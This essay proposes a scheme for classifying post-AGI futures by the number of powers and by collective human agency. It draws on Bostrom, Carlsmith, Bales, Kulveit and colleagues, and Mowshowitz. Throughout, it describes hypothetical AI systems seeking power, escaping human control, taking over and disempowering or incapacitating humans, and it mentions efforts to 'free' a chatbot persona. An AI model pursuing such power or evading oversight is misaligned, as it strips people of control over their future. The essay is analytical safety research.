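# Collective human control as a second axis for classifying futures after AGI

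## Counting powers, and the question the count leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can. People who write about the world after AGI often sort possible futures by the number of powers in them. One power may dominate all the others, or several may coexist with none able to command the rest. A power here is an actor that no other actor can overrule in its own sphere. It may be human, artificial or mixed, such as a state whose ministries consist largely of AI systems.

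The futures also differ in collective human agency, which is how far humans together, and not only a few of them, can determine economic, cultural and political outcomes and change them later. Crossing this with the number of powers gives a table of possible futures. Several authors have published parts of this table, but none proposed the whole, which combines their work with some additions.

### One power or several

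Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the set-theory term for a set with one member to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The domain has to include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies in space were close enough to matter.

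The definition does not specify who or what the agency is. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability in nearly every field) if nothing else could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. It does not have to be monolithic either. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, which contains many people pursuing their own ends, and he allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide what the singleton does.

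Some of his cases stretch the idea a long way. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, the cultures and values together would count as one agency, even without a capital or head of state. A moral code that favours those who follow it, and so spreads to everyone, could have the same effect. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could guarantee security and a few other background conditions and leave the rest to the people living under it.

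Bostrom uses one word for such different arrangements because each can solve global coordination problems. Without a single agency at the top, rival states may be unable to stop an arms race that none of them wants, or a race to colonise space that uses up the resources they are competing for. The drawback is that if a singleton fails, the whole civilisation fails with it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and foreign examples may inspire reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom therefore thinks singletons can be good, bad or neutral. He also thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one.

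A multipolar world has several powers, none of which can impose its will on all the others. Grace (2015), in *Event*, a workshop announcement from the research group AI Impacts, described it more narrowly as one in which society continues to contain many agents with similar influence. The broader definition is more useful for sorting futures because it also includes a world with two very powerful states and a dozen weaker ones.

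In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks which of the two outcomes to expect. He argues that it depends on how fast machines improve and whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. If a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly have finished before a second one starts. If the transition takes decades, several projects can make it at the same time. Bostrom looked at six strategic technology races of the twentieth century and found that the runner-up trailed the leader by roughly one month to five years. With a lead of that size, a project could complete a fast transition before its nearest rival began, but not a slow one. A leader might also decline to use its lead, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bostrom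 expects less restraint from an artificial agent, which need not share human organisations' risk aversion or their fear of splits within the ruling group.

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, considered this argument worth close study but far from settled. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that innovation is spread across many contributors. Hanson takes intelligence to be a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it", and he sees no plausible way for one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Brundage also cites Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds its progress. That finding weakens Bostrom's claim that a machine could take off by putting ever more effort into improving itself. These objections concern whether one power or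 several is likely to emerge, and they leave open how much say people would have in either case.

### Two variables and a table

A scenario matrix starts with a question about the future that nobody can answer by forecasting. The analyst picks two uncertain variables that affect the answer, divides each into a few levels and combines them in a grid. Each cell is a class of futures, and the analyst asks what such a world would be like, how it could come about and what might move it into a neighbouring cell. An electricity company might combine high and low gas prices with strict and lax climate laws, and plan for all four worlds without predicting which one will occur.

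To be worth an axis, a variable must separate cases that differ in a way that matters for the question, and it must add information that the other axis lacks. If the electricity company crossed the price of gas with the revenue of gas exporters, anyone who knew the price could guess the revenue, and half the cells would describe worlds that hardly ever occur. In information theory, the second condition means that the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty that remains about the second variable once the first is known, must be well above zero. The two variables can be correlated and still both be useful, as long as some values of one leave the other uncertain.

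The number of powers meets the first condition for the reasons Bostrom gives. A singleton can stop an arms race, and in a multipolar world neighbours can overtake a failing state or take in its people. Collective human agency clearly matters too. Whether it meets the second condition depends on how much we can already infer about it from the number of powers.

Other classifications take the form of a tree. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, starts from six constraints on machines, such as the energy cost of computing and the delay that the speed of light imposes, and follows the branches to four outcomes:

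- In the upper-bound scenario, machines stay below human level and never come to act without human instruction.
- In the ecosystem scenario they do act on their own, but they reach a limit before any of them can gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- In the multipolar scenario such an advantage is technically possible, and treaties or rivalry hold it off.
- In the singleton scenario one agent obtains it.

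Apart from the upper bound, these outcomes differ in whether one agent can dominate and whether it does. Human control comes up only incidentally, on the tree's ecosystem branch, where people depend so heavily on the interlocking agents that nobody can shut them down, much as with the internet or the power grid today. In a matrix, the analyst has to ask about human control at every count of powers, including singletons.

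### Making the count a quantity

A plain head count treats a superpower and a microstate alike, and it forces a ruling on whether each minor actor is a power at all. A weighted count eases both problems. Let $p_i$ be the share of total power that actor $i$ holds, so that the shares add up to 1. The effective number of powers is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two units of power, picked at random with replacement, belong to the same actor. If one actor holds everything, the probability is 1 and so is $N$. If $n$ actors hold equal shares, the probability is $1/n$ and $N$ equals $n$. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and 1 divided by 0.38 is about 2.6, so these three unequal actors count as about 2.6 equal ones.

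Political scientists use this formula to count the parties in a parliament, and economists use the sum of squares to measure market concentration. The composite scheme applies the formula to powers after AGI, but Bostrom does not; his distinction is qualitative. A few invented cases show how the formula works.

| Shares of power | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One actor with 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
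| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.7, and thirty actors with 0.01 each | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5, 0.3, and twenty actors with 0.01 each | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Four actors with 0.25 each | 0.25 | 4.0 |

Splitting the third actor into twenty small ones raises the figure only from 2.6 to 2.9, which seems right, since the two large actors still hold most of the power. The two rows at 2.0 are more worrying, because two equal rivals get the same number as one very large actor among thirty small ones, even though that large actor might well be able to overrule everyone else. Anyone who uses the effective number should therefore also report the largest share.

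The result also depends on what the shares measure. In a democratic world republic, a single agency would hold all the final authority, which gives an $N$ of 1, but millions of people might hold the wealth. Power also need not grow in proportion to resources. Takahashi points out that many prediction problems get harder polynomially or exponentially as they grow, so extra computing power generally brings only a logarithmic gain. An agent would need overwhelmingly more computing power than its rivals to be sure of dominating them.

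Counting powers also requires deciding first where one actor ends and the next begins. Three AI systems with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 count as 2.6 powers if they are rivals, but as one if they are copies that act on a common plan, for the same reason that Bostrom would count a world of fully convergent cultures as a singleton.

### The same count with and without humans

The formula has no term for the kind of actor that holds a share. If three actors hold shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective number $N$ is about 2.6, whether they are elected governments or AI systems that take instructions from nobody. Across the eight ways to label the three actors as human or artificial, the fraction of power in human hands ranges from 0 to 1 while $N$ stays the same. That fraction would be a poor measure of collective human agency, because it would be 1 if three human dictators held all the power.

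*Superintelligence* contains an economic version of the same problem. In one of its multipolar futures, the law protects property, but machines earn better returns on their capital than people do, so the machines' share of the economy gradually approaches 100 per cent. If the economy expands fast enough, people could still get richer in absolute terms while their share of it shrinks to almost nothing.

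Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the general point about AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend. He sees the main risk as practically all humans losing power for good, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many", and notes that discussions of the danger sometimes assume a single such system taking over the world. He considers a case where nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways, and where these systems drive and control most scientific, technological and economic growth. Even if they competed and cooperated with one another in complicated patterns, the human position would still look tenuous to him.

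He compares it with the position of chimpanzees. No single human or human institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are powerless next to humans. An effective number calculated for human states would be well above 1, but it would not measure how much say chimpanzees have.

Carlsmith is more cautious about another argument involving chimpanzees. Some writers hold that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that people should therefore hesitate to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds this suggestive but inconclusive, because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems. These reservations concern whether AI systems would come to dominate humans at all. The point about counting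 requires only that rivalry among the strong can coexist with the exclusion of everyone else, and one real case is enough to show that. It does not show how often the two would coexist after AGI. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, would start out with property, votes and legal rights, and rival powers might compete for their support.

Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human actors when people are a central part of them, and adds that they remain bound by human abilities and values in ways that a fully non-human corporation would not. A company could stop being a human actor in this sense without changing its name or market share, and without any AI system having sought power against anyone's wishes. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over societal systems, such as the economy, culture or the state, as AI replaces human participation step by step. It involves no sudden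 seizure of power, and the same governments and companies may still exist at the end, each with the same share of power it had at the start.

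## What it means for humans collectively to keep control

Anyone who claims that people could lose control of the economy or the state without someone seizing it has to know what control people have now. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject often leave this out. They define an actor as being in control if it can set goals it has a plausible chance of reaching, and then reliably reach them. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry, so growing food does not by itself give him control over whether he eats.

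The definition leaves out whatever would have happened anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, even if they want it, because the sun would rise without them. The definition also requires that the actor can replace old goals with new ones. The remaining requirements come from engineering and management theory. A government that wants stable food prices, for example, needs price statistics, an office that decides how to respond and a way to intervene. Its grain stocks must be large enough for a bad harvest, and its officials must not be selling the grain for private profit.

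Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that nobody could use a driverless taxi if the passenger had to specify every action along the way. The passenger chooses the destination and gives up the steering. Similarly, collective human agency concerns a society's broad economic, cultural and political outcomes rather than each step toward them.

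### What resembles control

People can live well without collective control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which the economy booms and people live comfortably on investments, state payments or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. If machines keep people comfortable whatever the people do, the people don't control their own comfort. By contrast, a poor fishing village that makes and enforces its own rules about the catch has a good deal of control but little wealth. The economist Amartya Sen brought welfare and control closer together by measuring welfare as the set of lives a person can actually choose, a view that *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) takes up. But someone could have a wide choice of private lives and still have no say over the laws and industries around them.

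Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society can drift away from what people want even when every AI system in it does as its users ask. Many definitions of "loss of control" don't cover this case because they refer to people failing to constrain an AI system. For example, every firm might tell its AI systems to cut costs, and the systems might do so by replacing staff. Because the staff were also the firms' customers, consumer demand would collapse, even though each firm got the savings it asked for and none chose that outcome.

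People can also lose control because of AI systems that gain none themselves. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Such courts may be unable to do their work even though the system that produced the fakes governs nothing. Conversely, they hold that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

Formal authority can outlast the power that used to go with it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass laws but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar end state, where people keep their voting rights but actual power has moved to optimisation processes that are indifferent to them. Both are projections. The nearest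 thing to a precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens than a state that taxes them. Kulveit and colleagues use it to illustrate how a government can become more independent of its people, but it does not show how far that would go in an established democracy.

Finally, people may take part in a decision without affecting it. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined one person's power over another as the extent to which the first can get the second to do something they would not otherwise do. By this definition, if policy would have been the same however people voted, they had no control over it, even with a turnout of 90 per cent. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added that power includes preventing options from being considered. Voters might therefore choose freely between two tax rates but never get to vote on whether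 an AI system should run the tax office.

Something close to this happened on a small scale in 2026, when Starbucks Korea ran a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had allegedly supplied. According to press reports that Chin and colleagues cite, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some of them signed without opening the attachments. Somebody later added the slogan without sending it up for approval, so the seven apparently had no effect on it.

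Dahl's comparison misses a kind of power that the political theorist Steven Lukes pointed out, the power to shape what people want. If AI systems steer voters' preferences, every vote may change policy, yet voters may still get only what the systems led them to ask for. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* leaves this kind of power for future work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines the disempowerment of individual AI users, counts agency as empowerment only if it is authentic. That standard is hard to apply to a whole society, because culture has always shaped what people want. Collective human agency has the same problem, so a world where AI systems steer people's preferences could score too high on it.

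### Who has to be in control

"Humans are in control" might mean that some human is in control, that many humans share control, or that humans can make a joint decision and carry it out. The composite scheme separates these readings and applies them to three invented worlds.

In the first world, a dictator commands the AI systems that run the army, the factories and the newspapers, and those systems obey nobody else. In the second, a rich population votes every four years, but AI systems run the economy and the state, and elections don't change what they do. In the third, everyone owns an equal share of the land and machines along a river. They all draw too much water, and each would accept a limit if the others did. Together they could enforce one, but they have no assembly, court or other procedure for agreeing on it.

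| World | Some human is in control | Many humans share control | Humans can decide and act jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator with obedient AI | Yes | No | No |
| Rich voters whose votes change nothing | No | They share the votes, but the votes carry no control | They can decide but cannot act on the decision |
| Equal owners who cannot coordinate | Each over a small part, nobody over the river | Yes | They have the means to act but cannot decide |

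If control by one human were enough, the dictator's world would get the highest score, even though almost everyone in it is powerless. Requiring shared control rules out that world but not the river world, where the river dries up although nobody chose that. The requirement can also lead to a mistake about the rich voters, because anyone who measured control by counting votes would conclude that they share it equally.

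Only the third reading rules out all three worlds. It still has to be combined with part of the second, because five dictators who settled everything by majority vote would also be humans deciding and acting jointly. Collective human agency therefore means how far people at large can form joint decisions about economic, cultural and political outcomes, make those decisions effective and change them later. The people in the river world score low on this measure even though no AI system has taken anything from them. Today's world would also score below the maximum because, as Chin and colleagues observe, humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives.

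### Joint decisions and group agents

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) builds on the account of what makes a group an agent in *Group Agency*, the 2011 book List wrote with Philip Pettit. On this account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. A firm, a court or a state can meet these conditions, but the pedestrians on a street cannot, because treating them as a single agent would explain nothing about what they do. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree deeply, as long as explaining its overall behaviour requires treating it as one.

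Majority voting alone does not guarantee that a group has a consistent view to act on. List and Pettit's theory gives much attention to this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three people must decide whether to replace an AI-run ministry. They agree that they should do so only if the ministry is doing harm and human officials would do better.

| | Is the ministry doing harm? | Would human officials do better? | Replace it? |
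|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for replacing the ministry and a majority also votes to keep it. The group could vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, but it would then replace the ministry against the wishes of two of its three members. It could instead vote only on the conclusion and give up having a joint view of the reasons. Either rule lets the group act. A population that wants to govern powerful institutions has to settle on such a rule, and giving everyone the vote does not guarantee that it has one.

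Humanity as a whole probably does not meet List's conditions, and philosophers still dispute whether any group does. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, sets List and Pettit's view against the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. The axis does not depend on the answer. List himself says that striking workers can bring about a joint effect while the agency stays with the individual workers. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without first forming a world government.

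Collective agency also comes in degrees. Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning, and learning from results. On this account, people have more collective agency when they can find out what is happening to them, settle on an aim, keep to a plan for years, and notice when it has failed. A country with honest statistics but a deadlocked parliament has some of these capacities and lacks others.

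### Bales on takeover and disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examines a narrower case, in which AI systems actively seize power. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that they gain a great deal of it, and asks whether humans must then lose theirs.

Bales thinks that assuming humans must lose power whenever AI systems gain it confuses two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, and when it is illegitimate, it disempowers the people subject to it. Power-to is the ability to do a wide range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and also leave many patients able to do more than before. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, since money and technology help with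 almost any goal. It takes a further argument to show that humans would lose power as a result.

Bales distinguishes three losses:

- Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life for themselves, for example because they can no longer get food, shelter or company.
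- Disenfranchisement means that humans lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

Dominating people would probably be worthwhile for an AI system only if it were strong enough to overpower them, yet weak enough that their labour would be useful or their interference a threat. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and accepts that it may not exist. Force would also have to work better than trade, and people might retaliate. In a multipolar world, they might ally with some AI systems against others.

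The other two losses depend largely on how broad the systems' goals are. A trading system whose goal is to give advice on one trade within the next minute needs little from the rest of the world. One whose goal is always to have more money, with no limit on time or method, might take resources that people need. That could incapacitate people without the system giving them an order, so this danger does not depend on the Goldilocks zone.

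Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment relatively strong if AI systems turn out to be far more capable than humans and to have goals of the second sort. But he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and regards the question as unsettled. The distinctions are useful however likely the bottom of the axis turns out to be. Bales mentions gradual change but sets it aside. The distinctions apply there too, because people can lose influence over civilisation whether or not an AI system set out to take it.

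Disenfranchisement comes closest to a loss of collective human agency, but one of Bales's examples is hard to classify as either. Humans keep control of most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Some would deny that these people are disempowered. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call them that, because he thinks it depends partly on how bad their situation is. Their place on the axis depends on the domain. They have a high degree of control over the Earth and almost none over the rest of the galaxy, so a single score covering both would be inaccurate for each.

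### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of disempowerment that can serve as levels on this axis. In relative disempowerment, humans remain well off in absolute terms but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, humans can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. The paper describes both conditions for the economy, culture and the state.

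If humans start with the whole economy, and total output then grows fiftyfold while human income triples, people are three times as rich but receive only 6 per cent of output. That would be relative economic disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if markets stop supplying costly goods that people need because humans account for so little of the demand. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could stay cheap even then.

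Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and spread knowledge of their cultures more widely, yet their cultures are marginal within the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish while machines produced and selected most of the world's culture. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, or AI systems use them as a resource in ideological struggles that humans barely understand.

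Citizens who are relatively disempowered might have less crime and better public services. They would still hold elections, but the state would depend less on their cooperation and could predict and prevent protests. If citizens were absolutely disempowered, the state would pursue its own survival at their expense, perhaps under laws they could not follow without an AI system's help.

The composite scheme uses these conditions as the lower two levels of the axis and puts broad human control above them, although Kulveit and colleagues do not present them as points on a scale. A society might be at different levels in different systems, for instance with a functioning democracy but an economy that hardly responds to people any more. An average would hide that difference, so it makes sense to place the three systems on the axis separately first.

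The axis concerns whether people can secure their needs for themselves, not their welfare, even though absolute disempowerment involves unmet needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who are absolutely disempowered to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed but can do nothing to make sure they will be fed tomorrow. In a world of relative disempowerment, people no longer set the direction of society as a whole, but they can still reliably get what they need for their own lives. The boundary is blurred, since a population might be comfortable for centuries without anyone finding out whether it could secure anything that the machines opposed.

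### Delegation that people can take back

People can delegate a task to an AI system without reducing anyone's control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity has lost its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it. The paper notes that a permanently disempowered humanity could still be materially prosperous. Delegation does not amount to disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

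The payments company Klarna shows how delegation can work out when those conditions hold. It handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant, which by its account did the work of 700 agents and held 2.3 million conversations in the first month. Chin and colleagues recount that service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and that the chief executive promised to rehire staff. Klarna could reverse course because its managers noticed the problem, they had the authority to act on it, and people who knew how to do the job were still available.

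A whole society could lose any of these. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a sequence in which delegation erodes human abilities until people can no longer challenge the systems they delegated to and the change becomes irreversible. The sequence is plausible but not inevitable. People who lose one skill often gain a better one. Chin and colleagues give the example of lighting a fire by rubbing sticks together, which few people can still do, but few need to because they can buy matches. This exchange is good as long as matches remain available. But if the replacement for a lost skill depends on the same AI systems that people might want to overrule, it does little to help people overrule them.

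Reversal also has to be possible in practice. Suppose a country may legally return its power grid to human operators at any time, but training them would take five years and nobody could run the grid in the meantime. Its people have a right they cannot currently use. If they kept a reserve of trained operators, they would have much more control, even with AI systems doing the same share of the daily work. So two societies can look identical from day to day but belong at different levels of the axis.

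The ability to change a decision later also matters because people can consent to giving up control. If a large majority freely voted to give an AI system permanent authority over everything, the population would have a high degree of collective agency on the day of the vote and almost none the day after. A placement on the axis therefore needs a date as well as a domain, and people's consent to an arrangement does not show that they can still leave it.

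### Does the axis combine two quantities?

One might object that the axis combines how much control humans hold with how widely they share it, though the two can vary separately. It places a world where one person holds all the power near the bottom, along with a world where AI systems hold 95 per cent of the power and everyone on Earth has an equal part of the rest.

The literature gives the objection some support. Bales does not count a process as disenfranchisement if humans play a central role in it, even if that process is the whims of a single dictator. By his definition, the people in the dictator's world are not disenfranchised as a species, although all but one of them have no say. Kulveit and colleagues likewise distinguish power concentration, where control passes to a small group of humans, from a handover to AI systems at the expense of humans generally.

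The axis answers one question, whether people at large can decide. That depends on both how much control humans hold and how evenly they share it. People at large cannot decide if humans hold only 5 per cent of control, even if they divide it equally, or if one human dictator holds all of it. Any numerical measure would have to reflect this, for instance by multiplying the two quantities instead of adding them.

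That justifies placing the dictator's world and the AI-controlled world at the same level, but the level doesn't show why each is there. To regain power, people would have to force or persuade one person to share it in the first world, and win it back from AI systems in the second. Their chances of success may also differ, since a dictator is mortal, though one with an obedient AI army would no longer need the soldiers and officials past dictators depended on. The moral stakes can differ as well. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is different from the loss of democratic control.

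The composite scheme keeps collective human control on one axis and records, for every low placement, whether humans hold too little power or too few of them share it. This works well at the extremes but less well in the middle, where a thousand oligarchs might hold 60 per cent of all power in one world and the whole population might share 30 per cent in another. The definition doesn't determine which world ranks higher, so an analyst who needs an answer must decide how much weight to give each quantity. A third axis would avoid that choice but would at least double the number of cells in the table.

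### Who counts as human?

The other objection is that "human" may not remain a stable category. People might merge with machines, for example by letting an implanted AI system make most of their choices. They might also upload themselves by running detailed copies of their brains as software. If an upload copied itself a million times, it could outvote a city, and control would appear to be spread over a million voters who all began as one person.

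Organisations are already hard to classify as human or non-human. List counts firms and states as non-human agents and suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. Taken literally, that would make a parliament's decision a non-human one. Carlsmith, by contrast, treats nations and corporations as human actors as long as people remain a central part of them. Dahl's comparison helps here. If a parliament would have acted differently had its members or voters judged differently, then people had some control over what it did. A company whose staff sign whatever its AI systems put in front of them fails this test, even if its entire board is human.

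This does not help with uploads or merged people, because there the doubt is whether the individuals making the judgements are human. An analyst can draw the boundary twice, once to include only biological humans and once to include uploads and merged people too. Collective human agency is high by either count if biological humans, uploads and merged people all take part in institutions that work, and low by either count if AI systems that came from none of them decide everything. In these cases the analyst need not settle what a human is.

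When uploads govern themselves well and biological humans have no say, collective human agency is high if uploads count as human and close to zero if they do not. Refining the axis will not settle which rating is right, because that depends on whose control matters morally. Bales considers a related case, a mixed civilisation of humans and AI systems in which the systems exert most of the control. If the systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, he suggests, their greater influence might be just once such a society existed. He adds that this would not make it a desirable outcome for people who are still deciding whether to create the systems.

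## Published schemes that combine human control with the number of powers

Seven published schemes for classifying futures with advanced AI cover part of the table made by crossing collective human agency with the number of powers, but none covers all of it. In some, human control is an axis, so the analyst sets its level first and then works out what the world would be like. In others, it is a result that the analyst finds in certain scenarios after writing them. In one set of takeover scenarios, the starting assumption is that humans have lost control.

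Any scheme groups together worlds that differ only in something it leaves out. Four invented worlds make this easy to check:

- In the Republic, an elected world government commands all the AI systems, and voters can replace it.
- In the Autocracy, one person commands all the AI systems, and nobody can replace that person.
- In the League, five democracies each command the AI systems of one national company, and their voters can change what the systems do.
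- In the Hollow League, the same five states hold the same elections, and every AI system still does as its users ask. But firms and ministries have handed over so much work that voters can no longer change how the economy or the state runs.

The Republic and the Autocracy each have one power, and the League and the Hollow League each have five. People at large can change course in the Republic and the League but not in the Autocracy or the Hollow League.

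### Who controls the future, and how many of them there are

*Stages of Survival*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), comes closest to fully combining the two axes. It divides the route to AGI and beyond into lettered stages. Nobody has an AGI at stages a to c, although by b somebody has a model that could become one. Stages d to g differ in how much control humans have, and each has versions for one, a few or many.

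| Stage | One | A few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| d. Humans control every AGI | One person or group controls them all | A few owners control some each | Many people have access to AGIs |
| e. Humans control some AGIs | Same as stage f with one AGI | A few groups, some outside human control | Many people have access, and some AGIs are outside human control |
| f. Most AGIs are outside human control, but humans control the future | One AGI or coordinated group | A few groups compete | Many groups compete |
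| g. AGIs control the future | One AGI or coordinated group | A few groups compete | Many groups compete |

That makes eleven situations, because a single uncontrolled AGI at stage e counts as stage f. The last stage, h, covers AGIs that go on to expand through space.

Mowshowitz expects the world to drift down this table by default, and also from left to right until stage f. Moving back is possible but often far harder. If someone works out how to make AGIs do what their owners want, he can imagine a world staying at stage d with one owner, or with a few who coordinate. He finds that much harder to imagine with many owners, because some would free their AGIs on purpose. People have already tried to "free" Sydney, a wayward persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He doubts that ordinary deterrence would stop such owners, so they would have to be unable to free an AGI.

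Mowshowitz includes stage f only for completeness. If AGIs were mostly outside human control, he sees little reason why they would leave the future to humans. Developers might have built them to do so, or the AGIs might be unable to coordinate with one another. Competition might also push the price of their services down to cost while humans kept control of taxes and law enforcement, so that the AGIs could never build up capital. He regards all of these as desperate hopes. Chin and colleagues, by contrast, think humans might keep control of the future even if they didn't control most AGIs. An analyst could estimate people's control over the future from their control over AI systems if Mowshowitz is right, but that estimate could be too low if Chin and colleagues are.

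The Hollow League shows that the estimate could also be too high. Its AI systems all obey their users, so the table's definitions put it at stage d with a few owners, in the same cell as the League. Stages f and g differ in whether humans control the future, but the definition of stage d refers only to control over the AGIs. Mowshowitz says that humans at stage d could still choose catastrophic outcomes, which he leaves outside the scope of the post, but in the Hollow League nobody chose the outcome.

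The Republic and the Autocracy also share a cell, because stage d with one owner covers any "individual or group in control of all such AGIs", whether a dictator or a government accountable to every adult on Earth. So the rows measure whether some human is in control, which is a weaker condition than collective human agency.

The columns also count different things at different stages. At stage d they roughly count the people or organisations that control AGIs, but at stages f and g they count groups of AGIs. A world at stage f, where humans supposedly run the future, would therefore stay in the same cell whether it had one human government or two hundred.

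Despite these problems, the scheme shows why the number of powers still matters after humans have lost control. According to Mowshowitz, when many AGIs compete, any concern they have for humans puts them at a disadvantage, and that concern has to last through many rapid rounds of change. A single AGI, or a few that face little competition, could more easily keep humans alive, if that were one of its goals. People at stage g have lost control of the future, but their chances of surviving may depend on the number of powers.

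The rows may be hard to apply, because an uncontrolled AGI could pay people to act for it, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether those people controlled the AGI or it controlled them.

### Schemes that settle one variable in advance

Three variables distinguish seven prominent stories of AI takeover: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what unwanted goals they pursue. Takeover here means that AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Four stories are slow and involve many systems. The other three are a fast takeover by one system, a fast takeover by many, and a slow one in which a single system eventually pulls ahead of the rest.

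The number of powers therefore varies from story to story, but human control is low in all of them by definition. The Republic, the Autocracy and the League are not takeovers. The Hollow League might be a takeover if its AI systems' goals turned out bad enough.

The three variables do not always capture how low human control falls, which still matters. In the "flash economy", a story by the researcher Andrew Critch, several AI systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth among themselves. Each tries to maximise production in its own industry. In the first year, many people get free housing and food. By the second, they depend completely on the machine economy, and any state that tries to slow it down falls behind. Eventually the systems use up so much farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people can no longer survive. People go from relative to absolute disempowerment,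 although the number of systems and their goals stay the same throughout.

Two of the slow stories also show why an analyst has to record how bad the systems' targets are, as well as what type of mistake produced them. In one by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, many gradually improving systems pursue targets such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported life satisfaction. People lose most of their control, but some of them may well survive. In Critch's "production web", many systems also improve gradually, but their target is output, and human extinction is the only likely ending. The systems in both stories faithfully pursue badly chosen targets, but the endings differ because output is a much worse stand-in for what people want.

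One two-by-two grid covers only futures in which power is concentrated, so the number of powers is not one of its axes. The horizontal axis is whether humans or AI systems hold the power, and the vertical axis is whether somebody sought it or it built up without anyone seeking it. A general who uses AI systems to seize the state is a human who sought power. The opposite corner includes an AI-run economy that gradually concentrates control in a few AI systems, although none of them sought it.

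Real cases would often be mixed, so both axes work better as spectrums than as pairs of categories. The vertical axis is also separate from how fast a change happens. A government might deliberately dismantle the courts over many years, whereas rival companies might release extremely persuasive AI systems within months and leave most people unable to judge what is true, though no company wanted that.

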